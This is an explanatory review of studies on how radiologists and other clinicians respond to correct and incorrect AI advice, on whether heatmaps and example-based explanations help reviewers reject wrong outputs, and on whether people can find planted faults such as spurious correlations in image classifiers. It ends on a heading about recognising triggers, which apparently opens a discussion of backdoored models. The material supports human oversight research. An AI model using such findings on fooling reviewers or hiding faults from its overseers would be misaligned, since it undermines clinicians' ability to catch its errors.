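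Hall lists other limits the researchers acknowledged, including the use of one company's software and readers with little experience of AI. But the basic finding has precedents. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) reports that in earlier research on computer-aided detection, an older kind of software that marks suspicious areas, incorrect prompts made readers miss cancers they had read correctly unaided. Pesapane's commentary *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* (2026) notes that American hospitals adopted that software widely before studies of hundreds of thousands of women failed to find the expected benefit.

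### Better results from a narrower search

Radiologists can benefit from looking at less of the image when the AI points to the right place. Gommers, Verboom and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, tracked the eye movements of 12 breast-screening radiologists with 4 to 32 years' experience. The radiologists read 150 mammograms, half of them with cancer, with and without a commercial AI system that scores suspicious regions from 1 to 100.

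With the AI, the radiologists' fixations covered 9.5% of the breast instead of 11.1%, and they spent 5.4 seconds looking at the area of the tumour instead of 4.4. Reading time hardly changed. The probability that a reader would rate a randomly chosen cancer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen healthy case (the area under the curve) rose from 0.93 to 0.97. Sensitivity rose from 81.7% to 87.2% and specificity from 89.0% to 91.1%, but either change could have been due to chance.

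The researchers call this a more efficient search, which is fair for the set as a whole. But these averages combine cases that the AI read well with any that it misread, and a system that is usually right will improve the average even if its few mistakes do harm. Taib's team filled almost half of its test set with such mistakes, so it could detect harm that would barely affect the overall score in Gommers's experiment. The two results are compatible, because a radiologist who concentrates on the marked areas will find more of the cancers inside them and may find fewer outside. According to AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo*, Gommers and colleagues themselves noted that AI may direct radiologists' eyes to suspicious areas in a way that raises concerns about automation bias.

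### False alarms on brain scans

Taib's readers coped well with false alarms, but they were experienced. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025) compared doctors with different levels of experience. An aneurysm is a bulge in an artery, and one that bursts in the brain can be fatal. The nine readers were three trainees with up to a year of experience in brain imaging, three qualified radiologists, and three specialists in brain imaging. They examined 20 scans of the brain's arteries. Commercial software had raised at least one false alarm on ten of the scans. On the other ten, it had marked only real aneurysms.

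Everyone read every scan twice, at least four weeks apart, once with the software and once without. In each session, they read half of the scans with the software and half without, so the order could not favour either condition as it might have in Taib's experiment. Readers rated each section of artery from 1, "certainly not present", to 4, "certainly present". The table covers the ten places where the software raised a false alarm, which gave 30 ratings per group.

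| Readers | Rated "certainly not present" without AI | Rated "certainly not present" with AI | MRI follow-ups recommended without AI | MRI follow-ups recommended with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trainees | 19 of 30 | 7 of 30 | 9 | 21 |
| Qualified radiologists | 18 of 30 | 14 of 30 | 7 | 9 |
| Specialists | 19 of 30 | 19 of 30 | 8 | 6 |

The AI's false alarms clearly swayed the trainees. The change among the qualified radiologists was small enough to be due to chance, and the specialists' ratings as a group did not change. Most of the ratings that rose with the AI had been a confident 1 without it, so the software created new doubts as well as reinforcing existing ones.

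Yet the trainees also gained the most. Their sensitivity rose from 69% to 100%, or about 11 more aneurysms found out of a possible 36 between the three of them. They also recommended 12 more MRI scans for harmless vessels. Their specificity fell from 81% to 66%, but with so few scans, this could also have been chance. Many doctors would accept that trade-off, because a missed aneurysm can kill, while a follow-up MRI mainly causes expense and worry.

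Three specialists are too few to show that specialists in general are immune to false alarms. The experiment also provides little evidence about missed aneurysms, because the researchers chose the scans for their correct marks and false alarms. Many readers trusted that the manufacturer had made the software highly sensitive and showed little concern about what it might miss, which is worrying in light of Taib's results. Some did warn that the software encourages complacency and that radiologists should still check every artery.

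False alarms may also affect work on ordinary chest X-rays. EMJ's *AI Speeds Chest X-Ray Reading but Not Accuracy* describes a prospective test of four commercial systems. The systems shortened reading times by 6 to 17 seconds per case for some radiologists, but accuracy did not improve and false positives increased.

### Gains and losses with a poor system

Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, measured how correct and incorrect AI advice affected people who had already given an answer. The 94 participants were 54 radiography students and 40 qualified radiographers, who take X-rays and sometimes interpret them. Each was assigned three of 21 examinations of the arm or hand and asked whether anything was wrong. After answering, they saw a heatmap, then the AI's verdict and stated confidence, and could change their answer. The AI had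 performed well in laboratory tests but was right on only 12 of these 21 examinations.

| Group | AI right: before and after its advice | AI wrong: before and after its advice |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 44.3%, then 57.3% | 59.0%, then 49.4% |
| Radiographers | 50.5%, then 65.2% | 68.6%, then 64.3% |

Students gained 13 points when the AI's advice was right and lost almost ten when it was wrong. Radiographers gained almost 15 and lost about four. These losses are much smaller than the gap in Dratsch's experiment, partly because Rainey and colleagues could measure them against the answers people had given on their own. Their participants had also committed to an answer before seeing the AI's, and had not first seen the AI get ten cases right.

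Participants working alone did better on the examinations that the AI got wrong than on those it got right. Human review is worthwhile because people and the AI made mistakes on different cases to some extent. If participants had known when to keep their first answer, they could have benefited from the AI's advice without being misled by its errors. Their overall accuracy still rose with the advice, from 52.2% to 60.6%, slightly above the AI's own 57.1%.

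The participants trusted the AI less as they went along, although nobody told them the right answers. On a scale from 0 to 5, trust fell from 4.1 to 3.4 among students and from 3.9 to 3.2 among radiographers. This suggests that they noticed some of the AI's errors, or at least disagreed with it often enough to doubt it.

Only the improvement with right advice was statistically reliable, not the difference between students and radiographers. The radiographers' loss of four points is based on only 39 decisions. The test conditions were also very different from those in a clinic. More than 40% of the participants used a mobile phone, on which a fine fracture is easy to miss, and their unaided accuracy was little better than chance.

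### Overruling AI and overruling a colleague

Some radiologists judge AI more harshly than they judge each other. Many breast-screening programmes use double reading, in which two radiologists examine every mammogram. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026) simulated a version in which the second reader could see the first reader's marks and accept them, dismiss them or add new ones. The first reader was either one of five radiologists or a commercial AI system. Four other radiologists acted as second readers for 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. The researchers randomly assigned both the type of first reader and whether to reveal it.

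Across both types of first reader, the 1,760 second readings, one for each breast that each radiologist reviewed, came out as follows.

| First reading | Second reader agreed | Second reader overturned it |
|---|---|---|
| Missed a cancer | 32 | 20 |
| Raised a false alarm | 201 | 193 |
| Found a cancer | 303 | 13 |
| Cleared a healthy breast | 943 | 55 |

By these numbers, the second readers caught 48% of the errors and wrongly overrode 5% of the correct readings. They had real skill at telling the two apart (d′ of about 1.6) but strongly preferred to agree (c of about 0.8). They overturned 49% of the false alarms but only 38% of the missed cancers.

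After accounting for whether the first reading was correct, the researchers found that the odds of a second reader overturning an error were about twice as high when the error came from AI as when it came from a colleague. This does not mean the probability doubled. If a colleague's error had a 40% chance of being corrected, for example, an AI error would have about a 57% chance.

This is the opposite of what automation bias predicts. It also differs from the result of an earlier experiment, in which people wrote all the advice but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from AI. According to *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings*, inaccurate advice in that experiment lowered accuracy regardless of the label. In Sossavi's experiment, the advice itself differed. The AI raised many more false alarms than the radiologists did, and some were probably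 easy to recognise. Second readers dismissed 63% of its marks on benign macrocalcifications (large, harmless calcium deposits), but only 21% of those on benign masses. Most of the AI's apparent disadvantage came from the correction of false alarms.

Before starting, the second readers also spent 30 minutes on sample cases and read a page about the AI's accuracy and common failures. Knowing who or what had made the first reading seems to have helped as well. The reported correction rate was 19.1% when the researchers revealed the source and 13.6% when they concealed it. These rates must use a different denominator from the table, in which second readers corrected nearly half of all errors. One of the researchers works for the company that makes the AI, which is a reason to want the study repeated independently.

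Greater suspicion of the AI also led the second readers to reject 13 of its correct findings of cancer, while they rejected none of their colleagues'. Final sensitivity was 85.2% when the AI read first and 90.7% when a radiologist did, although the AI and the radiologists had found similar shares of cancers in the first reading. Those percentages correspond to about 27 missed cancers with the AI first and about 17 with a radiologist first, so the 13 rejections more than account for the difference. Total accuracy was also lower with the AI first, at 80.8% against 85.0%. The second readers corrected a larger share of the AI's errors than of the radiologists', but the AI had made more errors.

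### Editing reports that AI has drafted

Newer systems draft a report on the whole scan for the radiologist to edit and sign. She has to check each statement in the draft and also notice what it leaves out.

*The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting* (2024) tested radiologists' use of simulated AI drafts that contained planted errors. The researchers concluded that drafts may save time without reducing diagnostic accuracy, even when they contain mistakes. But this was a pilot, and it compared clinically significant errors in only 30 reports that began as AI drafts and 29 that began from a normal template, so it could have missed a substantial rise in uncorrected errors. The researchers called for a large trial with real AI drafts before anyone draws firm conclusions about radiologists' vigilance.

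Radiology Business' *Radiologists see significant reduction in reading times with AI-generated reports* describes a larger experiment in which five radiologists used a research model's drafts to report on 756 chest X-rays. The share of drafts they approved without changes rose considerably over time, which the researchers took as a sign of growing confidence. The radiologists may have learned that the drafts were generally sound and stopped rewriting harmless phrases, but they may also have begun to read less carefully. The approval rate can't distinguish these explanations because it counts all unchanged drafts, good or bad. The researchers recommended studying how increasing confidence affects radiologists' decisions and diagnostic performance.

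Radiologists can be critical when asked to judge a finished report. *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation* (2026) cites a large study of chest X-rays in which readers found 70.5% of AI-written preliminary reports acceptable, compared with 73.3% of reports by radiologists. The readers judged that findings were missing from 18.5% of the AI's reports and 17.8% of the radiologists'. Almost one in five AI drafts may therefore omit a finding, which is the hardest kind of error to review. But radiologists who edit drafts at work also have to get through the day's list of scans, while people grading reports for a study have no other task.

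### What experience protects against

Many of the best-known demonstrations of automation bias did not involve experts. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine recruited participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk for tasks in which they had no stake, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Another two gave experts tasks unlike their normal work. The evidence for automation bias was much weaker when experts did realistic tasks, as they did in all four studies that found none.

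The survey is a useful warning against applying results from crowd workers to hospitals, but its tally can't settle the question. It covers many tasks besides reading images, and it counts nine studies but describes groups that add up to ten. Small studies can also fail to detect a bias that exists. Ziadeh and Knoche suggest that many crowd workers had no incentive to review the AI's advice properly, but lack of motivation is a poor explanation for Taib's results, because those readers did a task close to their daily work and still missed many more cancers with the AI.

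More experienced medical staff usually rely less on AI. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Aubreville, 2026), 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then with AI support. The AI improved their performance overall, but wrong advice led them to overturn correct initial judgements at a rate of 7%. Time pressure did not make these reversals more common but appeared to make them more severe. Participants who were more experienced or more confident in their own abilities relied on the AI less. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, another recent experiment, found that wrong advice lowered the diagnostic accuracy of early-stage trainees in breast imaging, while that of advanced trainees stayed stable.

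Experience seems to help most when the AI marks something on the image that an expert can check. A specialist who sees a mark on a brain scan can look at the spot and recognise a harmless loop in an artery, while a trainee may have no firm opinion to compare with the software's result. Dratsch's results suggest that experience offers only partial protection, since even the very experienced group gave the wrong rating more than half the time when the AI's suggestion was wrong. A BI-RADS category sums up an entire mammogram, so it is harder to refute by looking at one spot.

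There is much less evidence that experience helps readers find lesions the AI has missed. None of these experiments compared beginners with specialists on such lesions, so experienced readers may still do better. But sensitivity fell sharply in Taib's experiment even though the readers had a median of 14 years' experience, and the AI may have caused that fall. When the AI marks nothing, readers have to search the whole image as carefully as they would without the software, and their expertise is of little use on an area they pass over.

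Even a radiologist who recognises that the AI is wrong may not overrule it. Two of the readers in Kim and colleagues' experiment said they would feel compelled to follow up a mark they doubted, because of the legal consequences if they turned out to be wrong. Another said that the doctors who order scans become uneasy when they hear of an AI finding, so the radiologist has to justify disagreeing with it.

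Long experience with an AI system may make its errors harder to notice. In an editorial that Hall quotes, the radiologist Paola Clauser warns that people who are used to an AI performing well might overlook a change in its performance after an update to the software or the mammography machine. A radiologist could be very good at recognising cancer and still have no reason to suspect that a system she trusts has begun to miss more of it. Clauser recommends that each hospital regularly test its system on a separate set of cases representative of its own patients.

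## Do heatmaps and other explanations help reviewers spot a wrong output?

A reviewer who sees only a model's answer has to judge it against her own reading of the image. Many developers therefore add an explanation, most often a heatmap, a coloured overlay meant to show which parts of the image influenced the output. If a model labels a husky "wolf" and the heatmap highlights the snow instead of the dog, the reviewer has a reason to distrust the label. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the US Food and Drug Administration has also called on developers to make their models' logic as transparent as possible, so that clinicians can review the reasoning behind a result.

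Heatmaps can help reviewers catch a wrong output only if the heatmap for that output looks wrong and reviewers notice and act on it. There is reason to doubt both conditions, the first because of how most heatmaps are made and the second because of the results of experiments with clinicians.

### How software makes a heatmap

The most common explanation method in medical research is Grad-CAM (gradient-weighted class activation mapping). In *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of medical imaging models, and 20 of the studies used Grad-CAM.

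Grad-CAM explains convolutional neural networks, which pass an image through layers of filters. Each filter in the last of these layers responds to some visual feature, such as fur or a bright edge. It produces a coarse grid of numbers, often 7 by 7, with high values wherever it detects the feature. The rest of the network converts the grids into a score for each label. To make a heatmap, the software works backwards from a score:

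1. It takes the label to explain, usually the one the model chose, such as "wolf".
2. For each cell in each grid, it calculates the gradient, which is how much the "wolf" score would change if the number in that cell rose slightly.
3. It averages the gradients across each grid, which gives every feature a single weight. A positive weight means that more of the feature raises the "wolf" score.
4. It multiplies each grid by its weight, adds the grids together cell by cell, and replaces negative totals with zero.
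5. It stretches the result over the photograph and colours it, typically from blue for low values to red for high ones.

In symbols, the heat in row i and column j is

heat(i, j) = max(0, Σₖ wₖ Aₖ(i, j))

where Aₖ(i, j) is the response of feature k in that cell and wₖ is the feature's weight.

Suppose a model used only two features, snow with a weight of 0.6 and a curled tail with a weight of −0.5. A background cell with a snow response of 5 and a tail response of 0 gets a heat of 3. A cell over the dog's tail, with a snow response of 1 and a tail response of 4, gets −1.4, which the software replaces with zero. The map highlights the snow, as the reviewer would hope, but it doesn't show the tail, which is the best evidence that the animal is not a wolf.

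A heatmap also shows where the model found its evidence, but not how the model interpreted it. A model that mistakes a harmless cyst for a tumour will probably highlight the cyst, which is where a radiologist would expect it to look. The map is too coarse to show fine detail, since one cell of a 7-by-7 grid covers 32 by 32 pixels of an image 224 pixels wide. The colours can mislead too. In *An interpretable ultrasound-based deep learning system for early breast cancer*, for example, the developers rescaled their heatmaps to run from 0 to 1, so the colours show only relative intensity. If software rescales each map separately, the strongest area is always red, even when the evidence there is weak.

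A model may also reach the right answer with a heatmap that looks odd, and a reviewer who rejects answers for that reason will raise her wrongful override rate.

### Obvious clues that clinicians missed

In 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested heatmaps in conditions that should have made errors easy to spot. They surveyed 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. Participants reviewed nine cases of acute respiratory failure, each with symptoms, test results and a chest X-ray, and judged whether the patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. They assessed two cases without AI as a baseline, six with an AI model's estimate for each disease, and the ninth with advice from a hypothetical colleague. According to The Hospitalist, a medical news publication, the researchers randomly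 assigned 226 participants to see heatmaps with the AI's predictions and 231 to see the predictions alone.

In three of the six AI cases, the researchers used deliberately biased models. One rated pneumonia as likely in anyone aged 80 or over, and another overestimated heart failure in patients with obesity. The heatmaps for these models clearly showed the bias. For example, the age-biased model's heatmap highlighted signs of age such as low bone density, although pneumonia is a lung disease.

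| AI advice | Correct diagnoses without heatmap | Correct diagnoses with heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 75.9% | 77.5% |
| Biased model | 61.7% | 63.9% |

Participants' accuracy was 73% without AI, and biased predictions lowered it by 11.3 percentage points. Heatmaps restored only 2.2 of those points, a difference that was not statistically significant, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*. When the model was sound, heatmaps were associated with a similar gain of 1.6 points. If heatmaps had helped participants spot the bad advice, the gain should have been much larger with the biased models.

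The biased advice mostly led clinicians to diagnose diseases the patients did not have. Live Science's *Biased AI can make doctors' diagnoses less accurate* reports that participants also chose the correct treatment less often. They chose it 70.3% of the time without AI and 55.1% of the time with the biased models, whether or not they saw heatmaps.

Jabbour told The Hospitalist that her team had expected participants to notice such obvious faults and stop relying on the predictions. She has since pointed out that clinicians need to understand what heatmaps are for and what a particular one shows. Two thirds of the participants did not know that AI could be systematically biased by patients' demographics. Someone who has never heard of a model using age as a shortcut may take a heatmap that highlights the spine for a technical quirk. Other participants may barely have looked at the heatmaps.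 Ud Din and colleagues cite an eye-tracking experiment in which physicians paid no more attention to heatmaps when the AI's advice was unsafe than when it was safe.

None of Jabbour's participants were radiologists, who routinely read chest X-rays and might have reacted differently. The survey also showed a heatmap only when the AI gave a disease a score of at least 50 out of 100, so the heatmaps couldn't alert anyone to a disease the AI had missed. The survey therefore mainly tested whether heatmaps help people spot false alarms.

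### Radiologists who followed wrong advice less often

Specialists did appear to benefit in *Evaluating Cognitive Biases in AI-Assisted Mammography Interpretation*, a 2026 experiment by Pesapane, Latronico and colleagues. Six breast radiologists, two each with low, medium and high experience, read 200 mammograms, half showing cancer. They read the set first unaided, then with AI recommendations, and finally with the recommendations and Grad-CAM heatmaps, with at least a month between sessions. Without telling the radiologists, the researchers moved 30% of the AI's recommendations up or down by one category on a scale like BI-RADS.

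That produced 60 altered recommendations and 360 readings of them in each AI session. The radiologists saw the advice before deciding in half of these readings and gave their own answer first in the other half. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports how many times they followed the altered advice.

| When the radiologist saw the advice | Followed it without heatmaps | Followed it with heatmaps |
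|---|---|---|
| Before deciding | 65 of 180 (36.1%) | 32 of 180 (17.8%) |
| After an initial reading | 61 of 180 (33.9%) | 31 of 180 (17.2%) |

The second row counts cases in which a radiologist changed a correct first reading to the AI's wrong one. Committing to an answer before seeing the AI's, as some researchers recommend, made little difference to how often the radiologists followed wrong advice.

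When they saw the wrong advice first, the least experienced pair followed it most often, in 41.7% of cases, and heatmaps reduced this to 20.0%. The most experienced pair followed it in 30.0% of cases without heatmaps and still did so in about one in six with them. With only two radiologists in each group, one unusually trusting person could have produced much of the difference.

Heatmaps appeared to halve the rate at which reviewers followed wrong advice shown first, from 36.1% to 17.8%, but the researchers' statistical model gives a smaller effect. After adjustment, the odds of following this advice were 44% lower with heatmaps, which would reduce the rate from 36.1% to about 24%. For advice shown after an initial reading, the odds were 39% lower, which also gives a rate of about 24%.

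A bigger problem is that the sessions were in a fixed order, as in the experiment by Taib and colleagues. The heatmaps always came last, after the radiologists had read the same 200 mammograms twice. A month is long enough to forget most of them, but a radiologist may remember a striking case, and if she had puzzled over it twice, she might be surer of her opinion the third time. She had also spent a whole session with an AI that gave altered recommendations on nearly a third of the cases, and could have begun to suspect it even without being told the right answers. The radiographers and students in the experiment by Rainey and colleagues lost trust in a poor AI system in this way. Either effect would make people follow fewer wrong recommendations in the final session, with or without heatmaps.

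The results can't show how much of the drop came from the order of the sessions. On mammograms with unaltered advice, accuracy was 86.2% without AI and 90.1% with AI and heatmaps, so the radiologists had not simply started ignoring the AI's advice. But this compares the last session with the unaided one. We would need to compare the last two sessions to tell whether the radiologists had also become warier of good advice. A second group that read with AI twice and never saw a heatmap would also have helped separate the effect of the heatmaps from that of the order.

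### Why the two experiments disagree

The order of the sessions may explain part of the disagreement. Jabbour's team compared two randomly assigned groups, so practice and growing suspicion could not favour the heatmaps. Their experiment also had 76 times as many participants, although each judged far fewer cases.

Pesapane's heatmaps may also have helped by showing radiologists where to look. The radiologists could examine the highlighted tissue and decide for themselves how suspicious it looked, without judging the model's reasoning. Breast radiologists are trained to do that, and another look at the image may be enough when the recommendation is only one category off. Jabbour's participants could benefit only by judging the model's reasoning and concluding that a model influenced by bones was not really detecting pneumonia.

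In an earlier experiment led by Susanne Gaube, 223 physicians diagnosed eight chest X-rays with advice. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI advice on x-rays improves interpretation among nonexperts* reports that they were more accurate when an annotation marked the area the advice was based on. The results do not show whether the annotations would help anyone reject wrong advice, and the article mentions previous research in which explanations increased reliance on AI even when it was wrong.

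A less encouraging possibility is that radiologists noticed a mismatch between the recommendation and the heatmap. Pesapane's team created the errors by changing the AI's recommendations, but the heatmaps apparently came from the original model. If so, a mammogram might carry a more suspicious rating than the model had given it, next to a heatmap that showed nothing of interest. When a model makes a mistake of its own, the recommendation and the heatmap come from the same calculation, so they are more likely to agree.

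A larger experiment with radiologists and mammograms supports Jabbour's result. *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions* used heatmaps that a senior radiologist had drawn by hand, with red for a high probability of cancer. Some participants could also see numerical ratings of the features behind the AI's suggestion. Ud Din and colleagues report that across 2,760 decisions by 92 radiologists, neither heatmaps alone nor heatmaps with numbers reduced reliance on wrong suggestions. However, radiologists had to click a button to see the heatmaps, so some may have seldom opened them. In Pesapane's study, radiologists had heatmaps on display throughout the last session.

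More detailed explanations can even make reviewers less accurate. Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025), in *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, tested several levels of explanation for breast cancer diagnosis with 28 clinicians. According to Ud Din and colleagues, these ranged from a confidence score, through maps of the tumour's location, to more elaborate maps with confidence scores. Clinicians diagnosed less accurately with the more detailed explanations than with the AI's answer alone. They also found the explanations harder to understand, and their trust in the AI did not change.

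Other studies of heatmaps have found similar results. In one of the better studies in the review, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain MRI scans and were right 82.5% of the time unaided, 87.7% with AI, and 88.5% with AI and heatmaps. The 0.8-point gain from adding heatmaps could have been due to chance, and 31% of the decisions that people changed because of the explanations got worse. In an emergency department, 45 physicians who saw Grad-CAM heatmaps with AI readings of chest X-rays for COVID-19 did not change their diagnoses. Heatmaps may still help a specialist check a marked spot, but the evidence that they help people reject wrong answers comes mainly from six radiologists who always saw the heatmaps last.

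### Explaining an answer with similar examples

Another way to explain an output is to show the reviewer similar images from the model's training data. This might help because people often reason by comparison, and a poor match with the image under review could reveal that the output is wrong.

Ford, Kenny and Keane (2020), in *Play MNIST For Me!*, tested this with a classifier of handwritten digits. Their software identified the features that mattered most to the classifier's decision, then found the three training images closest to the new image on those features. For example, when the classifier mistook a 6 for a 0, people saw three training images labelled 0 that looked somewhat like sixes. In two experiments with a total of 349 people, participants rated their agreement that each classification was correct, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). A comparison group saw three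 unrelated digits instead.

People rated wrong classifications as slightly more correct when they saw the examples. The average rating was 1.82 with examples and 1.62 without in the first experiment, and 1.40 with and 1.24 without in the second. Ratings of correct classifications hardly changed. Ford and colleagues suggest that people could see the classifier had been consistent but had learned from misleading data, which can make a mistake easier to forgive.

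The effect was small, and the average participant still clearly disagreed with the wrong answers. Almost any adult can tell a 6 from a 0, so a shift of a fifth of a point is unlikely to make many people accept a misread digit. A similar shift might matter more for a borderline shadow on a scan, where the reviewer is less sure.

People also rated errors as more correct when they saw more of them. In the first experiment, the average rating was 1.23 when 3% of the classifications were wrong and 1.93 when 30% were. People may have grown used to mistakes, or the single error among the 30 images in the 3% condition may have been unusually blatant. But trust in the classifier fell as errors became more common, whether or not people saw examples.

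In *Explaining Classifications to Non-Experts*, Ford and Keane (2022) then tested the effect of lacking expertise. They showed 96 English speakers familiar digits and the numerals of Kannada, an Indian language whose script these participants were unlikely to know. Before each set, participants saw a standard version of every numeral with its label. Each set had 12 correct classifications and nine wrong ones, each shown with three similar examples.

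| | Familiar digits | Kannada numerals |
|---|---|---|
| Errors that people identified | 77% | 43% |
| Correct answers that people accepted | almost 100% | 90% |
| Average rating of errors (1 to 5) | 2.15 | 3.15 |
| Helpfulness of examples for errors (1 to 5) | 3.49 | 3.71 |

The percentages correspond to a d′ of about 3.4 for the familiar digits and 1.1 for the Kannada numerals, so people were much worse at telling right answers from wrong with the Kannada numerals. They spent about 15 seconds on each error in both sets, and found the examples for the Kannada errors at least as helpful as those for the familiar digits. Someone who can't read the script may see four similar shapes and take the resemblance as confirmation, without knowing which small stroke turns one numeral into another.

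Everyone in this experiment saw examples, so the results don't show whether they helped or hurt. The examples were not enough to make up for missing knowledge. The software chooses them by the same features that led the model to its answer, so when that answer is wrong, the examples may share the resemblance that caused the error.

### Similar cases and contrasting evidence in medicine

Ud Din and colleagues nevertheless conclude that example-based explanations are more promising than heatmaps in medical imaging. Of their 51 studies, 37 tested heatmaps or other methods that score the importance of parts of the input, and 11 tested example-based methods. This second category is broad, covering similar past cases, counterfactuals (altered versions of an image that would have changed the model's answer), and displays of the evidence on both sides.

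Only six of the 51 studies directly tested whether explanations protected clinicians against wrong advice. Two found an improvement, two found harm, one found no effect and one had mixed results. Both improvements came from designs that had clinicians make comparisons themselves. In one, ten clinicians saw a "judicial" display with evidence for and against a diagnosis. Their diagnoses were more accurate than with a standard single prediction, and their trust better matched the quality of the advice. In the other, 16 clinicians saw similar past cases instead of an overlay that justified the AI's answer. Their accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9%, and specialists benefited most.

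When the classifier in Ford's digit experiment mistook a 6 for a 0, reviewers saw three example zeros, all of which supported the mistake. A contrasting display, like the judicial one, would have shown some sixes as well. When the model is wrong, such a display gives the reviewer evidence for the right answer, if that answer is among the alternatives. This may explain why examples can make errors more persuasive in one experiment and less persuasive in another.

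But 26 clinicians are very few to support a general claim. Under the review's own rules, a study with 10 to 19 clinicians can't count as having a low risk of bias, and the second group's gain was only about two percentage points. The largest study behind the preference for examples compared counterfactuals with two kinds of heatmap in 118 non-experts. Counterfactuals did better on understanding, trust and satisfaction, but liking an explanation doesn't mean it helps someone catch an error.

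The contrast between heatmaps and example-based explanations is also less clear than the review's conclusion implies. In one of the studies it cites against heatmaps, the explanations tested included prototypes, which are typical examples that a model learns and compares with parts of a new image. The review itself classifies prototypes as an example-based method. In that study of six clinicians, explanations raised confidence in wrong predictions as well as right ones. In another study, ten clinicians went along with the AI 86% of the time on cases that the researchers had chosen because the AI was wrong, and the format of the explanation made no difference.

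Clinicians' opinions are a poor guide to which explanations work. About three quarters of the studies that measured understanding or trust reported an improvement, but only two of the six that measured protection against wrong advice did. In a test of six types of AI explanation, 27 ophthalmologists often understood less than they thought. None of the 51 studies followed clinicians over time to see whether they learned to use explanations better or stopped looking at them.

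## Can people find a systematic fault in a vision model?

A reviewer uses a heatmap to judge one output. A systematic fault is harder to find because every output she checks may be correct. For example, a model that recognises birds by the blue sky behind them will label thousands of bird photographs correctly and fail only when a bird is on the ground.

To find the fault, she would have to suspect that the model was giving right answers for the wrong reason, guess the reason, and test her guess on bird photographs with no sky. She would also not know at the start whether the model had a fault. Researchers who study debugging usually plant a fault themselves, so they know what people should find. The main experiments of this kind with human participants date from 2020 to 2024. Newer work often uses AI agents to search for faults. These agents are language models that can run experiments on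 another model.

### Where faults come from

*Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020) classifies faults by whether they arise in the training data, in the model's parameters (the numbers it learns during training), or in the images the model receives in use.

| Source of the fault | Example | What a reviewer would probably see |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Every bird in the training photographs has blue sky behind it | Correct labels, until a bird appears somewhere else |
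| Parameters | A bug in the code resets some parameters to their starting values | Many wrong labels |
| Unfamiliar inputs | A dog-breed classifier receives breeds it never learned | A wrong label for every such dog |

Faults in the parameters or the inputs tend to produce wrong labels that people can notice. A spurious correlation, such as the one between birds and sky, may produce no wrong labels during testing, because developers often take their test and training photographs from the same source. Incorrect labels in the training data, another kind of data fault, can teach a model mistakes that are easier to see.

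Before involving any participants, Adebayo's team checked whether heatmaps reveal these faults. They trained a classifier on photographs in which every bird had a sky background and every dog had a bamboo forest behind it. The classifier could tell sky from bamboo with 97% accuracy in pictures without an animal. Heatmaps for this model highlighted the backgrounds, so a person looking at them had a fair chance of finding the fault.

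Heatmaps were much less useful for the other faults. When the researchers gave 10% of the training photographs the wrong label, the heatmaps for those photographs looked much the same as they would have with the right labels. Some heatmap methods gave almost the same picture after the researchers reset the model's upper layers, which destroyed much of what it had learned. When given small pictures of clothes, a model trained on everyday photographs produced heatmaps similar to those of a model trained on clothes. Someone who relied on heatmaps alone could easily conclude that a badly broken model was working.

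### Fifty-four people test a dog classifier

Adebayo and colleagues then asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. Participants saw photographs of four dog breeds at a time, with the model's labels and heatmaps. The heatmaps came from three related methods that estimate how much each pixel affects the model's answer. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend the model for sale, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"), and gave a reason.

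| Model | Median rating with Gradient heatmaps | With SmoothGrad | With Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Relies on backgrounds | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Trained on wrong labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Participants also rejected a model whose top layer the researchers had reset, and one that received only breeds it had never learned. For each of these models and the one trained on wrong labels, participants decided mainly by the labels it predicted and rarely mentioned the heatmaps.

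The model that relied on backgrounds got a more mixed response. Its median ratings were low with two of the heatmap methods, but some participants still recommended it. With Integrated Gradients, this model and the sound one both had a median rating of 3.

With every heatmap method, most of the participants who rated this model explained their rating by saying that the heatmap did not highlight the part of the image they expected. They apparently didn't think this was serious enough to reject the model outright, probably because its labels looked right. A model that recognises the background will name the breed correctly as long as each breed appears against its usual background, and the participants had no photographs that would show it failing.

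It makes some sense to trust correct labels over a strange heatmap, since the customer is buying labels. But a tester who understood the problem could have asked for photographs of the same breeds in other places. If the model got those wrong, the hidden fault would have shown up as wrong labels, which these participants were good at judging.

Adebayo and colleagues acknowledge that dog breeds may have made it unusually easy to rely on labels. People who know nothing about the subject can't tell whether the labels are right, so they might pay more attention to the heatmaps or just trust the model. The experiment was also small and tested heatmap methods that were current in 2020.

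Other experiments from that period were no more encouraging. Adebayo and colleagues cite one by Alqaraawi and colleagues, in which heatmaps improved people's understanding of an image classifier but gave them little help in predicting its answers to new images. This seriously limits the use of heatmaps for debugging, since the point of finding a fault is to know where the model will fail next. Adebayo and colleagues also cite two experiments that cast doubt on whether heatmaps help people debug wrong predictions.

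### Recognising a trigger from generated images

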